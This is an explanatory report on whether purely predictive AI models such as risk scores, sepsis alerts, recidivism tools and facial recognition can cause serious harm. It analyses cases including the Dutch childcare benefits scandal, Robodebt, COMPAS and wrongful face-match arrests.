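# Can purely predictive AI models cause serious harm without generating or acting?

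## What is a purely predictive model, and what counts as serious harm?

A purely predictive AI model takes an input and returns a label, a score or a probability, and does nothing else. Banks use such models to estimate whether a borrower will repay, hospitals to identify patients who may soon deteriorate, and biologists to predict the shape a protein folds into. Most accounts of severe AI danger instead concern systems that produce something harmful, such as instructions for a weapon, or that pursue goals. Regulators and researchers need to know whether prediction alone can do comparable damage, because if it can't, they can leave classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories) to ordinary product-safety and discrimination law and direct safety effort elsewhere.

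Much current safety work passes over classifiers. Under SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, a risk counts as catastrophic only if a model gives expert-level help with a weapon, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without human supervision, or evades control (*California SB 53*, 2025, reproduced in the policy archive AGORA). The law has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, *Trust but Verify*, 2026). The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers only general-purpose AI and risks at the frontier of its abilities. The 2025 edition also covered bias and privacy, the topics under which a hiring filter or a credit score would most naturally have come up.

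Some researchers want to make highly capable AI safe by restricting it to predictions, an approach *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) discusses as Oracle AI. If prediction can do serious damage by itself, that restriction provides less safety than it appears to.

### Prediction, generation and agency

A predictive model might estimate the chance that tomorrow's 8 a.m. flight will leave late. A generative model produces new items, such as text, images, molecules or genetic sequences, so it could write an itinerary for a week in Lisbon. An agentic system chooses and carries out actions over several steps to pursue a goal. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) gives the example of a system that plans a trip, makes the bookings and checks them against the traveller's other commitments.

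Some authors use "predictive AI" more narrowly. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) uses the phrase only for predictions that inform decisions about people. In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Wang, Kapoor and colleagues criticize much the same group of systems and would treat each one as illegitimate until its developer justifies how it avoids a set of recurring flaws. Any inquiry into catastrophic harm needs the wider sense, which also includes models of molecules and proteins.

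The boundaries between these categories are less sharp than the definitions suggest, and language models are the clearest case. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in existing text. From the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A few lines of ordinary software can turn this predictor into a generator without changing the model, by repeatedly picking a likely token, adding it to the text and running the model again. A thousand rounds of this produce an essay.

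In *The Scientist AI*, an overview of the design that the research organisation LawZero is pursuing, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree. It depends on the range of actions open to a system, whether the system prefers some outcomes to others, and its intelligence. They say a language model that only matches the distribution of human text has no goals, but developers can easily give it some through further training or the software they wrap around it.

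A score becomes a decision once someone sets a cut-off. Suppose a fraud model gives a benefit claimant a score of 0.62. Nothing happens to the claimant until an official rules that everyone above 0.6 loses their payments pending an inquiry. From then on, the model in effect decides who gets paid. Choosing 0.6 also involves judging whether it is worse to miss a fraudster or to cut off an honest claimant, which data can't settle. Such judgements can also be built into the model. Fornasiere and colleagues point out that a plain classifier doesn't favour any of its categories, but one whose designers artificially doubled the weight on a category does.

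Protein structure predictors are also hard to classify, because their output is a long list of coordinates, which looks more like a product than a score. They still count as predictive because the coordinates are estimates about a molecule that the user has already specified. But Bengio and colleagues class AlphaFold 3, the best known of these tools, as general-purpose AI because people can adapt structure prediction to many other tasks, including the design of certain small proteins.

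### The model and the system around it

Something outside the model usually turns a predictor into a generator, or a score into a refusal. We use "system" to mean the model together with the people, rules and other software that use its output.

Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, argue that an institution which adopts a predictive model is changing a policy, and that evaluators should follow the chain from the prediction to the human decision to the outcome. Their examples from education suggest how much can depend on what happens after the prediction. At Georgia State University, a data-driven advising programme raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points in a six-year randomised trial. An observational study of Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropouts found little or no effect. The comparison is rough because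 the studies differ in method and in the age of the students, but the Georgia programme did at least tie its data to a protocol for advising students. In another case, an employment service gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool that recommended a programme for each jobseeker, but the caseworkers largely ignored it, so its predictions could do little good or harm.

A model that only makes predictions can still be at fault for harm, and so can the company that sold it. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* describes vendors who sell predictive tools by promising full automation and, when a tool performs badly, point to fine print that warns against using it on its own. This spreads responsibility thinly across everyone involved, often by design.

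### How often is a prediction wrong?

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that a model flags. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag. A false positive is a non-case that it flags. Liu and colleagues cite an outside test of the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used hospital tool that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening condition. The model missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%, while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalised patients.

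A doctor or a police officer cannot judge from these two measures alone how far to trust a flag. They also need the base rate, which is how common the predicted property is in the population they apply the model to. Suppose an agency runs a test with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity on 1,000,000 people, of whom 100 have the property.

| | Have the property | Lack the property | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
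| Flagged | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 989,901 | 989,902 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The test finds 99 of the 100. It also flags 1% of everyone else, and because everyone else is such a large group, that comes to 9,999 people. Only about 1% of those flagged are true cases. In general, with base rate $b$, sensitivity $s$ and specificity $c$, the share of flags that are correct is

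$$\frac{s\,b}{s\,b + (1-c)(1-b)}.$$

If 10% of the population had the property instead of 0.01%, about 92% of the people the same test flagged would have it. With the original 100 cases, specificity would have to rise to about 99.99% for even half the flags to be correct. Overall accuracy is also a poor measure here, because a model that flagged nobody would classify about 99.99% of these people correctly, compared with about 99% for the test.

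How much harm 9,999 false positives cause depends on what the system does with a flag. With the same model and the same error rates, those people might each lose a morning to a second, better test, or they might all be wrongly arrested.

Many models return a probability instead of a flag, so two more properties matter: calibration and discrimination. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the cases it rates at 70% have the outcome. Discrimination, a statistical term unrelated to unfair treatment, is how well a model ranks cases with the outcome above cases without it. Statisticians often measure it as the probability that a random case with the outcome scores higher than a random case without it, so 50% is no better than chance.

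A model can be well calibrated but discriminate poorly, or the reverse. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't discriminate at all between wet and dry days. A hospital model that ranks every patient correctly but halves every probability discriminates perfectly, yet it will falsely reassure many patients. Calibration also tends to get worse when a model is used in a new setting. If its developers built it where one patient in ten had a disease, and a clinic uses it where one in fifty does, its probabilities will probably be too high. Liu and colleagues warn that buyers often cannot rely on a vendor's performance figures, because the population or task in use usually differs from the one the developers had in mind.

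### Four routes from prediction to harm

The most familiar way a predictive model causes harm is through someone acting on a wrong score. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which explains when companies must report serious incidents, gives four examples of indirect harm from AI systems, none of which requires a model that writes anything or pursues a goal. A faulty reading of a scan leads a physician to the wrong diagnosis. A credit score wrongly marks someone as unreliable, and the lender refuses the loan. A model labels a patient low risk, and the doctor overlooks an illness that would otherwise have been easy to spot. A recruitment filter rejects well-qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity.

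People can also use a correct score to do harm. For example, a face recognition model is working exactly as its makers intended when a secret police force uses it to pick a dissident out of a crowd.

Sometimes a prediction changes the outcome it predicts because people act on it. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail can lead depositors to withdraw their money, which makes the bank more likely to fail. Researchers call this performative prediction.

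Finally, people can use a model's scores to search for harmful things. For example, a chemist can use a model that rates molecules for toxicity to avoid poisons or to look for them.

Predictive models can cause harm through accurate predictions as well as wrong ones. The usual remedy for algorithmic harm, a more accurate model, helps when the problem is wrong scores, at least if the people using them know what the scores mean. But each improvement in accuracy makes the dissident's position worse, and a more accurate toxicity score can better guide people towards toxicity as well as away from it.

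### Would the harm have happened anyway?

Because all these routes run through people or other software, it is easy to blame the model too much or not at all. The counterfactual test asks whether the harm would still have happened, at the same scale, without one part of the system. The European Commission's draft uses a version of this test, under which a malfunction is a cause if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred in its concrete form without it. Indirect effects count, so the malfunction can still be a cause when a human decision comes between the score and the injury. SB 53, in AGORA's text, takes a related approach. Information from a model does not count towards catastrophic risk if people could get much the same information elsewhere, and harm from a model combined with other software does not count unless the model contributed materially.

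To apply the test, one has to specify what would have been used instead of the model, which is seldom nothing. Liu and colleagues use Johnson and Zhang's (2022) term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for what an organisation would do without a predictive model, which is typically to follow manual rules about who has priority. In pretrial detention, the alternative is the judge's own discretion. Rules and judges also make mistakes, sometimes more biased ones, so a model can wrong people without making matters worse.

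The phrase "at the same scale" matters because a flawed score can harm everyone in a national database in the same way overnight, whereas a prejudiced clerk can harm only the people whose files reach one desk. Even if some of the harm would have happened without the model, most of it might not have.

The test doesn't settle how to divide the blame, because several parts of a system can each be necessary for the harm. For example, if people go hungry because a score put them under suspicion and a rule then automatically stopped their payments, both the score and the rule pass the test. The test also gives an odd answer when two causes were each sufficient. If two separate targeting systems select the same house, removing either one changes nothing, so neither counts as a cause under the test.

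### How much harm is serious?

A rough scale with four levels is enough to compare very different cases:

- Harm to individuals, such as a wrongful arrest or a fatal missed diagnosis.
- Harm to thousands, where one system repeats the same injury across a population.
- Harm to a society, where the damage reaches institutions or a public life on which even people whom no model ever scored depend.
- Catastrophe, meaning mass death or destruction on a comparable scale.

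European law starts at the bottom of this scale, since a single death is enough to count as a serious incident. Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system's failure leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment. For fundamental rights, however, the European Commission's draft would require reports only of significant, large-scale interference. Its examples are all predictive models in use: a recruitment system that excludes people by ethnicity or gender, a credit score that shuts out certain neighbourhoods, and a biometric system that often misidentifies people of particular ethnic backgrounds. The EU has postponed its obligations for many such systems from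 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review.

The draft also adopts a distinction made by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that tracks AI incidents. The OECD calls an event an AI incident if harm occurred and an AI hazard if harm could have occurred. Most of the evidence on welfare scores concerns incidents, while the argument about biological models is mostly about hazards. The OECD also has a category more severe than the serious incident, the "AI disaster", which *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* presents alongside the European definitions.

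California's law sets a high threshold for harm. AGORA's text of the law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The law covers only broad, adaptable models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, which excludes nearly every classifier in use. The harm must also arise from a single incident, whereas predictive systems tend to harm people one case at a time. A benefits score that ruined 50,000 households through 50,000 separate letters would therefore fall outside the definition, however large the total harm. The legislature was targeting frontier models and had no reason to cover benefits offices, so a classifier's absence from the law is not evidence that it is safe.

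## What harm have risk scores done in welfare, medicine and criminal justice?

Developers build a risk score from an institution's past records, such as benefit applications, hospital bills or arrests. These records seldom contain what the institution wants to predict, so the developers choose a target variable to stand in for it. A court that wants to know who will commit another crime only has records of whom the police arrested again, and a welfare office looking for people who aren't entitled to their benefits has to rely on a list of applications that officials checked and corrected. The model learns which features of past cases tended to go with the target and scores each new case accordingly. Managers often set the cut-off based on how many cases the staff can handle in a month.

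### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state reimburses part of parents' childcare costs, up to 96% for low-income households. It pays in advance and calculates the final entitlement afterwards, so a mistake on the form turns into a debt. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how harshly the tax authority collected these debts. Officials could reclaim everything they had paid and stop future payments because of a missing signature on a childcare contract or a late payment of the parent's own contribution. The bill easily came to tens of thousands of euros. If a parent they had labelled a fraudster owed more than €3,000, officials by default also recorded "deliberate intent or gross negligence", which ruled out paying in instalments. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. Some parents lost their homes or jobs, and some marriages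 broke up under the strain.

The authority's benefits service began using a risk classification model for childcare and rent benefits in April 2013. Every month, before payments went out, the model scored new applications and changes to existing ones by how likely they were to contain an error. *Indicatoren gebruikt bij het risicoclassificatiemodel voor kinderopvangtoeslag door de jaren heen*, an official list of the model's inputs, includes the distance from home to nursery, how many times the applicant had moved and how many debts they had outstanding. Another input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The weights kept changing as the service supplied new examples of correct and incorrect applications.

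Officials then checked the highest-scoring applications by hand. *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, a 2022 government analysis, points out that the model never decided anyone's entitlement. But selection alone could cause harm, because a new applicant received nothing until an official finished the check. Amnesty International writes that selection also suspended payments to people who already had a benefit, whereas *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), the benefits service's own study, reports that they kept receiving their old amount during the check.

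The 2022 analysis compared the people selected for childcare checks with all childcare claimants between 2015 and 2019:

| | Selected | All claimants |
|---|---:|---:|
| Dutch nationality | 79% | 96% |
| Has a partner | 23% | 86% |
| Average yearly income of applicant | €14,948 | €38,485 |
| Median age of citizen service number | 2 years | 28 years |

The age of a person's citizen service number was used to measure how long they had lived in the country. Nobody can say how much nationality alone raised a score, because the model combined its inputs and most of the people it selected stood out on several of them. Part of the pattern also comes from the scheme itself, because the poorest families receive the largest benefits and so risk the largest repayments. The Dutch data protection authority nevertheless ruled in July 2020 that using nationality in this way was unlawful and discriminatory.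 The service shut the model down the same month.

The number of families harmed is still in dispute. More than 69,000 parents applied for redress, and the government has recognised roughly 40,000 of them as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported, citing seven people close to the assessments, that at least 20,000 of these parents were not victims. According to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026), the finance ministry did not expressly deny this but said it could not settle the number without reassessing every file. Even if NRC's sources are right, many thousands of families were harmed.

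Some of the affected families had children taken into care, and EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported that the government was not, for now, carrying out its promised review of those files. A court in The Hague has held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent, and three members of parliament have put questions to the government about the ruling (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026). The government may also miss its target of offering extra compensation by the end of 2027, because the foundation that handles many of the claims completes about 300 a month and would need to complete 675, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026).

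### Was it the model or the rules?

Most victims of the scandal came to officials' attention by some route other than the model, although people often cite it as a case of an algorithm ruining tens of thousands of lives. Of the more than 80,000 people whom the model selected for either benefit, the government had recognised about 5,500 as victims by January 2024. They made up roughly one in seven of all recognised victims, though the two counts date from different years. The share could exceed a quarter if NRC's sources are right and all 5,500 are genuine. The families whose case first exposed the scandal lost their benefits because officials suspected their childminding agency. The National Ombudsman reported on 232 of these families in 2017.

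The benefits service's study provides the best evidence on what the model added. Staff compared 600 childcare applications selected by the model with 600 selected by a much cruder rule, checking people who received large benefits. Each group contained 100 applications for each of five outcomes (benefit stopped, cut by at least 45%, cut by less, unchanged, raised) and 100 from recognised victims. Among the other 500 applicants in each group, the government had recognised 146 as victims in the model's group and 145 in the comparison group. Officials telephoned the model's group slightly more often and marked more of them for special treatment (233 of 600, against 186), which sent every later change to a manual check. The service concluded that it had no evidence of harsher treatment after selection by the model.

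Two professors checked the design and results, but the agency was still investigating itself. Because staff had fixed the mix of outcomes in advance, the near-identical victim counts can't show whether people selected by the model lost their benefits more often than people selected by the rule. The study also compares two ways of being selected, but for many parents the problem was being selected at all. Officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70% of the cases the model selected, and 3,085 of about 26,000 selected childcare applications ended with the label of intent or gross negligence.

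If the service had kept its recovery rules but never built the model, officials would probably have picked cases from another list and ruined a similar number of families, although fewer of those families might have been poor, single-parent or foreign. With the model but without those rules, a flag would have led to a phone call and a corrected form. This suggests that the recovery rules account for most of the financial ruin, while the model helped determine who was exposed to it and also discriminated by nationality, which was a separate wrong. Amnesty International, which investigated the model because of that discrimination, calls it a "small but important" aspect of the scandal.

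Tweede Kamer's parliamentary inquiry, *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), blames the cabinet and parliament for making bad laws, the tax authority for breaking them, and the courts for failing to protect people. It concludes that these failures led to small mistakes being treated as fraud. It also finds that risk-based checks violated the rights to privacy and equal treatment. The scores were used in ways their makers had not planned. Officials attached them to fraud teams' files and used them to help pick addresses for joint inspections. A later review by the accountants PwC found that this sharing had not directly led to benefits being cut. Even so, officials could plausibly come to read a score for clerical error as a score for dishonesty.

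The Dutch privacy watchdog warned in its report on 2023 that government agencies were still widely using ill-considered algorithms and that "very little has changed", according to Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024).

### Robodebt: mass harm without a learned model

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, did something comparable with simple division. The government took a person's yearly income from the tax office, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported while on benefits. Someone who was unemployed for half the year and earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the other half made A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. They therefore appeared to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight in which they had truthfully reported no income. Unless they could disprove this with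 old payslips, the government used the difference as the basis for a debt.

In 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved a settlement and found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million of it. A royal commission that reported in 2023 heard from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after receiving demands for payment.

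Australia's Robodebt scheme used no trained model, but automation greatly increased its scale. Officials had used income averaging before, but when a person reviewed each case they processed roughly 20,000 a year. Robodebt processed that many in a week. The false debts came from the averaging and from a decision to make claimants disprove them. Without any machine learning, Australia produced more false debts than the Netherlands did, which is a reason for caution in attributing the Dutch harm to machine learning.

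### Medicine

In the next case the score allocated help, so harsh rules can't explain the harm. Many American health systems use software to find patients who would benefit from extra care, such as a dedicated nurse and earlier appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large teaching hospital with their later health. At the score that automatically qualified someone for the extra-care programme, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients.

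The model was trained to predict the cost of a patient's future care, and did so quite accurately. American hospitals spend less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, by about $1,800 a year in this sample, partly because Black patients have worse access to care. The model therefore correctly predicted lower costs for Black patients than for equally sick white patients. The hospital used predicted cost as a stand-in for need, which seemed sensible, and so underestimated how much care Black patients needed. The researchers calculated that ranking patients by illness instead would have raised the Black share of those automatically selected from 18% to 47%.

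That calculation comes close to isolating the effect of the target, because it changes nothing else in the system. Doctors could overrule the score, but they corrected only a small part of the gap. The study did not measure how many people became sicker or died because they were left out of the programme, so the extent of the harm is unknown, though the industry estimated that tools of this kind covered around 200 million Americans a year. The bias proved easy to reduce. The researchers worked with the manufacturer on a target that combined cost with health, which removed 84% of the bias in a test on national data. In 2024 the US health department issued a rule requiring health providers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination by such tools.

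Epic's sepsis model, whose low sensitivity the previous section described, had the more basic fault of ranking patients' risk poorly. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Given one patient who developed sepsis and one who didn't, the model scored the first higher only 63% of the time, compared with the 76 to 83% Epic had reported. About one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Of the 2,552 patients who developed sepsis, the model caught only 183 whom doctors had not treated in time.

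Epic's sepsis model was a bad product, but there is little evidence that it injured patients. Doctors also miss sepsis without a model, and patients it failed to flag still received ordinary care. It would have done harm if nurses became less watchful when no alert came, or stopped reading alerts because so many were false, but the study measured neither. Epic released a revised version in 2022 and advised hospitals to tune it on their own patients. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues later examined the original model on older Michigan data in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024). They found that its better-looking results probably came largely from signs in the records that doctors already suspected sepsis. It ranked patients correctly 87% of the time over the whole hospital stay, but only 53% of the time before a doctor had ordered a blood culture.

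A classifier did well in a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports on about 106,000 women randomly assigned to one of two screening methods. In the standard method, two radiologists read every scan. In the other, a model scored each scan for risk, sent low-scoring scans to one radiologist and high-scoring scans to two, and marked suspicious areas. Screening with the model detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, and didn't cause more false alarms. Cancers that surfaced between screenings, which are often dangerous, were 12% less common with the model, but that difference could be due to chance. Earlier results from the trial showed that the model reduced radiologists' reading by 44%.

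The trial's control group shows what would have happened without the model. The trial also had advantages that the benefits office lacked. The developers could train the model on confirmed cancers instead of a proxy, and a high score led only to a closer look by a second doctor.

### COMPAS and the limits of fairness

Judges in many parts of the United States see a score for how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The best known is COMPAS, made by the company Northpointe. In *Machine Bias* (2016), Angwin, Larson and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica followed more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, for two years. Among defendants who were not charged with another offence, 45% of Black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 23% of white defendants.

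Northpointe replied that a given score meant about the same risk of reoffending for Black and white defendants. Among those with medium or high scores, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended, so a judge who relied on the score was not overestimating Black defendants' risk.

Both sides had their figures right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two kinds of fairness conflict as a matter of arithmetic. Let $b$ be the share of a group that reoffends, $s$ the sensitivity of the score, and $v$ the share of flagged people who do reoffend. The share of non-reoffenders who get flagged is then

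$$\frac{b}{1-b}\cdot\frac{1-v}{v}\cdot s.$$

If $v$ and $s$ are the same for two groups but $b$ differs, the false positive rates must differ too. For example, if $v$ and $s$ are both 60%, the score flags 40% of the people who don't reoffend in a group where half do, but 10% in a group where a fifth do. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result for scores with many levels. A calibrated score can give people with the same outcome the same average score in both groups only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect. In Broward County, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended, as measured by new charges, though police do not charge everyone who offends.

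The theorem applies to judges as much as to software, so removing COMPAS would not have removed the conflict. It might not have changed accuracy much either. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, gave people recruited online short descriptions of 1,000 of the Broward defendants. Their pooled guesses were right 67% of the time, and COMPAS was right 65% of the time. ProPublica's data don't show how many jailed defendants would have gone free without the scores, which the counterfactual test requires.

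### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Dutch cities also score welfare recipients. Reporters at Lighthouse Reports gained unusual access to Rotterdam's model and tested it with invented profiles. The risk scores of a struggling mother and a migrant man rose further when the reporters made them young and poor at Dutch. Amsterdam tried to avoid this. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025) describes how the city built Smart Check, a model that picked out welfare applications for investigation. It used 15 characteristics, excluding nationality, gender and age, and learned from about 3,400 earlier investigations. The developers consulted outside experts and a council of welfare clients, which opposed the project.

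The first version still wrongly flagged migrants and people without Dutch nationality more often than others. The developers changed the weight of different cases in the training data, which largely closed the gap on the old records. In 2023, the city tried the model on about 1,600 real applications, and this time it was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. The model also did no better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating, and the city abandoned it that November.

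The pilot probably harmed few people, because the city had a comparison ready and was willing to stop. But its result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to fix such systems by careful engineering, because a correction that worked on past applicants failed on the next ones.

### Should institutions use these scores at all?

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan argue that failures like these recur because such systems are meant to make decisions about people by predicting their future. Three of the seven problems they identify are familiar by now: the target differs from what the institution wants, the people scored differ from those in the training data, and technical fixes don't remove unequal performance between groups. They add that an accurate prediction need not lead to a good decision. Knowing that a defendant is likely to miss a court date, for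 example, doesn't show whether jail or a text message reminder would work better.

They also doubt that anyone can predict social outcomes well. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest that supports this doubt. The organisers gave 160 teams thousands of facts about each of some 4,000 families and asked them to predict outcomes such as a child's school grades or a family's eviction. The best entries were only slightly more accurate than a simple formula with four inputs. The remaining two problems are that people can rarely contest a score effectively and that they change their behaviour to suit it. The authors argue that the seven problems together undercut the case for using these systems, which developers justify by their accuracy, fairness and efficiency.

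Without risk scores, people would still have to make these decisions, and they may make them worse. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) studies bail in New York City, where judges must estimate whether a defendant will fail to appear in court. It calculates that using a model's scores to release the lowest-risk defendants first could have cut failures to appear by up to 25% without jailing more people, or cut the number in jail by up to 42% without increasing failures to appear. Judges had been releasing many of the riskiest defendants and detaining safer ones.

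That is a large potential gain, but it comes from a simulation in which judges follow the score, and real judges often don't. In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) found that this produced only a small increase in releases, which faded as judges returned to their old habits.

The reply is also stronger for some decisions than for others. A judge has to guess about the future, so a better guess is useful and may keep people out of jail. But whether a benefits form contains an error is a fact about the present that an official can check. The benefits office can review a random sample of forms, simplify the forms so that parents make fewer mistakes, or stop treating a missing signature as fraud.

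## What harm do surveillance and military targeting classifiers do?

Classifiers used for surveillance and military targeting can do harm when they are right, such as when they pick a dissident out of a crowd, so better accuracy doesn't necessarily reduce the harm. Wrong matches also put innocent people in jail. Better accuracy makes wrong matches less likely, but police and armies tend to use a tool more as it improves. If a developer halves the error rate and the police then run three times as many searches, the number of wrong matches goes up by half.

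### How does face recognition match a face to a list?

Facial recognition software finds a face in an image and adjusts it to a standard size and angle. A neural network then turns the face into a list of several hundred numbers. Developers train the network on many photographs so that two pictures of the same person give similar numbers and pictures of different people don't. To identify a stranger, the software compares their numbers with those for every face in a database and gives each pair a similarity score.

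In live use, a facial recognition system compares passers-by on a street camera with a watch list and alerts officers when a similarity score passes a threshold. In a retrospective search, an investigator submits a still from, say, a shop's camera and gets back the most similar faces from police or driving-licence photographs.

Larger databases produce more false matches. If two unrelated faces pass the threshold with probability $f$, a search of $N$ faces gives about $Nf$ false matches on average. A one-in-a-million chance and a database of 10 million give about ten false matches per search. The culprit may not be in the database, in which case every candidate is innocent.

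Police usually check a facial recognition match by showing the candidate's photograph to a witness. This safeguard is weaker than it seems, because the software chose that person for their resemblance to the culprit. In the first publicly known American case of a wrongful arrest based on a false match, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for stealing watches, after a security contractor who had only seen the shop's footage picked him out of a set of photographs.

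### How many people have police wrongly arrested?

The highest published count of wrongful arrests in the United States based on false facial recognition matches is fifteen. It comes from Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*, a report on Robert Dillon, who sued in June 2026. The ACLU of Georgia, a civil liberties group, lists at least fourteen, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* had at least nine documented cases as of March 2026. The true number is probably higher than any of these, because a Washington Post investigation summarised in the AI Incident Database found that police often didn't tell defendants they had used the software.

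Most of the people in the known cases are Black, though Dillon is white. Biometric Update notes that the best algorithms now show very small differences between groups in US government tests, although most algorithms have shown some bias.

A false facial recognition match can put the wrong person in jail for months. In July 2025, US marshals arrested Angela Lipps, 50, at gunpoint in Tennessee while she was babysitting four children. She spent about six months in jail and is suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake*. A detective in Fargo probably would not have come across her without the software, so the match passes the counterfactual test.

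In most of these cases, ordinary police work would also have prevented the arrest. In Florence, Kentucky, police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 for cheque fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank at the time. He says in his complaint that department policy allowed officers to use face recognition matches only as leads. In November 2026, a federal judge let his lawsuit against the detective proceed, ruling that the constitution forbids arrests based only on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026)).

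Errors with licence plate readers follow a similar pattern. The Institute for Justice (2026), a public-interest law firm, attributes about a third of the mistakes it identified to the machine and the rest to officers who typed in the wrong details or misread the result. In San Diego, for example, police looking for a red Alfa Romeo arrested all three people in a different one, which had been five miles from the crime.

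Stricter rules can greatly reduce police use of facial recognition. Detroit police made three known wrongful arrests using the technology, and their searches were down 91% from 2023 after a 2024 settlement and tighter rules, according to the OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026).

### Current use in the United States and Britain

Use of facial recognition is growing elsewhere. The Washington Post reported in May 2025 that police in New Orleans had spent two years receiving live alerts from a private network of more than 200 cameras. American immigration agents now use a phone app, Mobile Fortify, to compare a person's face with government databases of about 200 million images. 404 Media, the news site that revealed the app, reported that people can't refuse a scan and that the government keeps the photographs for 15 years,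 even those of citizens. Congressman Bennie Thompson said immigration officials had told his committee's staff that agents may treat a match as definitive and ignore a birth certificate that contradicts it. Illinois and Chicago said in a lawsuit filed in January 2026 that the app had been used for more than 100,000 scans.

Treating the match as definitive means not checking it against other evidence. That check would have saved Osorio, who could at least show where he had been. But most of the app's effects on people come from correct matches. Whether those effects count as harm depends on one's view of the deportations the app is used for, and measuring the app's accuracy can't settle that question.

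Live face matching has become much more accurate. The Metropolitan Police reported that in the year to September 2025, its cameras in London scanned more than 3 million faces and contributed to 962 arrests, with ten false alerts. Eight of the ten people misidentified were Black. The older software that police use to search custody photographs is less accurate. When Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested it, the false positive rate at one setting was 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. In January 2026, the government announced that it would increase the number of live face recognition vans from 10 to 50.

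London's cameras produce only ten false alerts a year, so the main question is who goes on the watch list. The list now mostly contains people wanted by the courts or the police, but the cameras would work just as well with a list of people who had attended a protest.

### Xinjiang's Integrated Joint Operations Platform

Police in Xinjiang, a north-western region of China where Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim peoples live, use a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. It combines data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits, and sends police the names of people to investigate. For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch and a security firm took apart a copy of the police's app for the platform. The app listed 36 types of people for special attention, including people who rarely socialised with their neighbours and people who collected money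 for mosques with "enthusiasm". It also prompted officers to investigate anyone who used too much electricity or whose phone had gone offline.

Some of the platform's rules were simple. For example, police were to investigate if a car's driver wasn't its registered owner. The platform may therefore have involved less machine learning than officials advertised, much like Australia's Robodebt.

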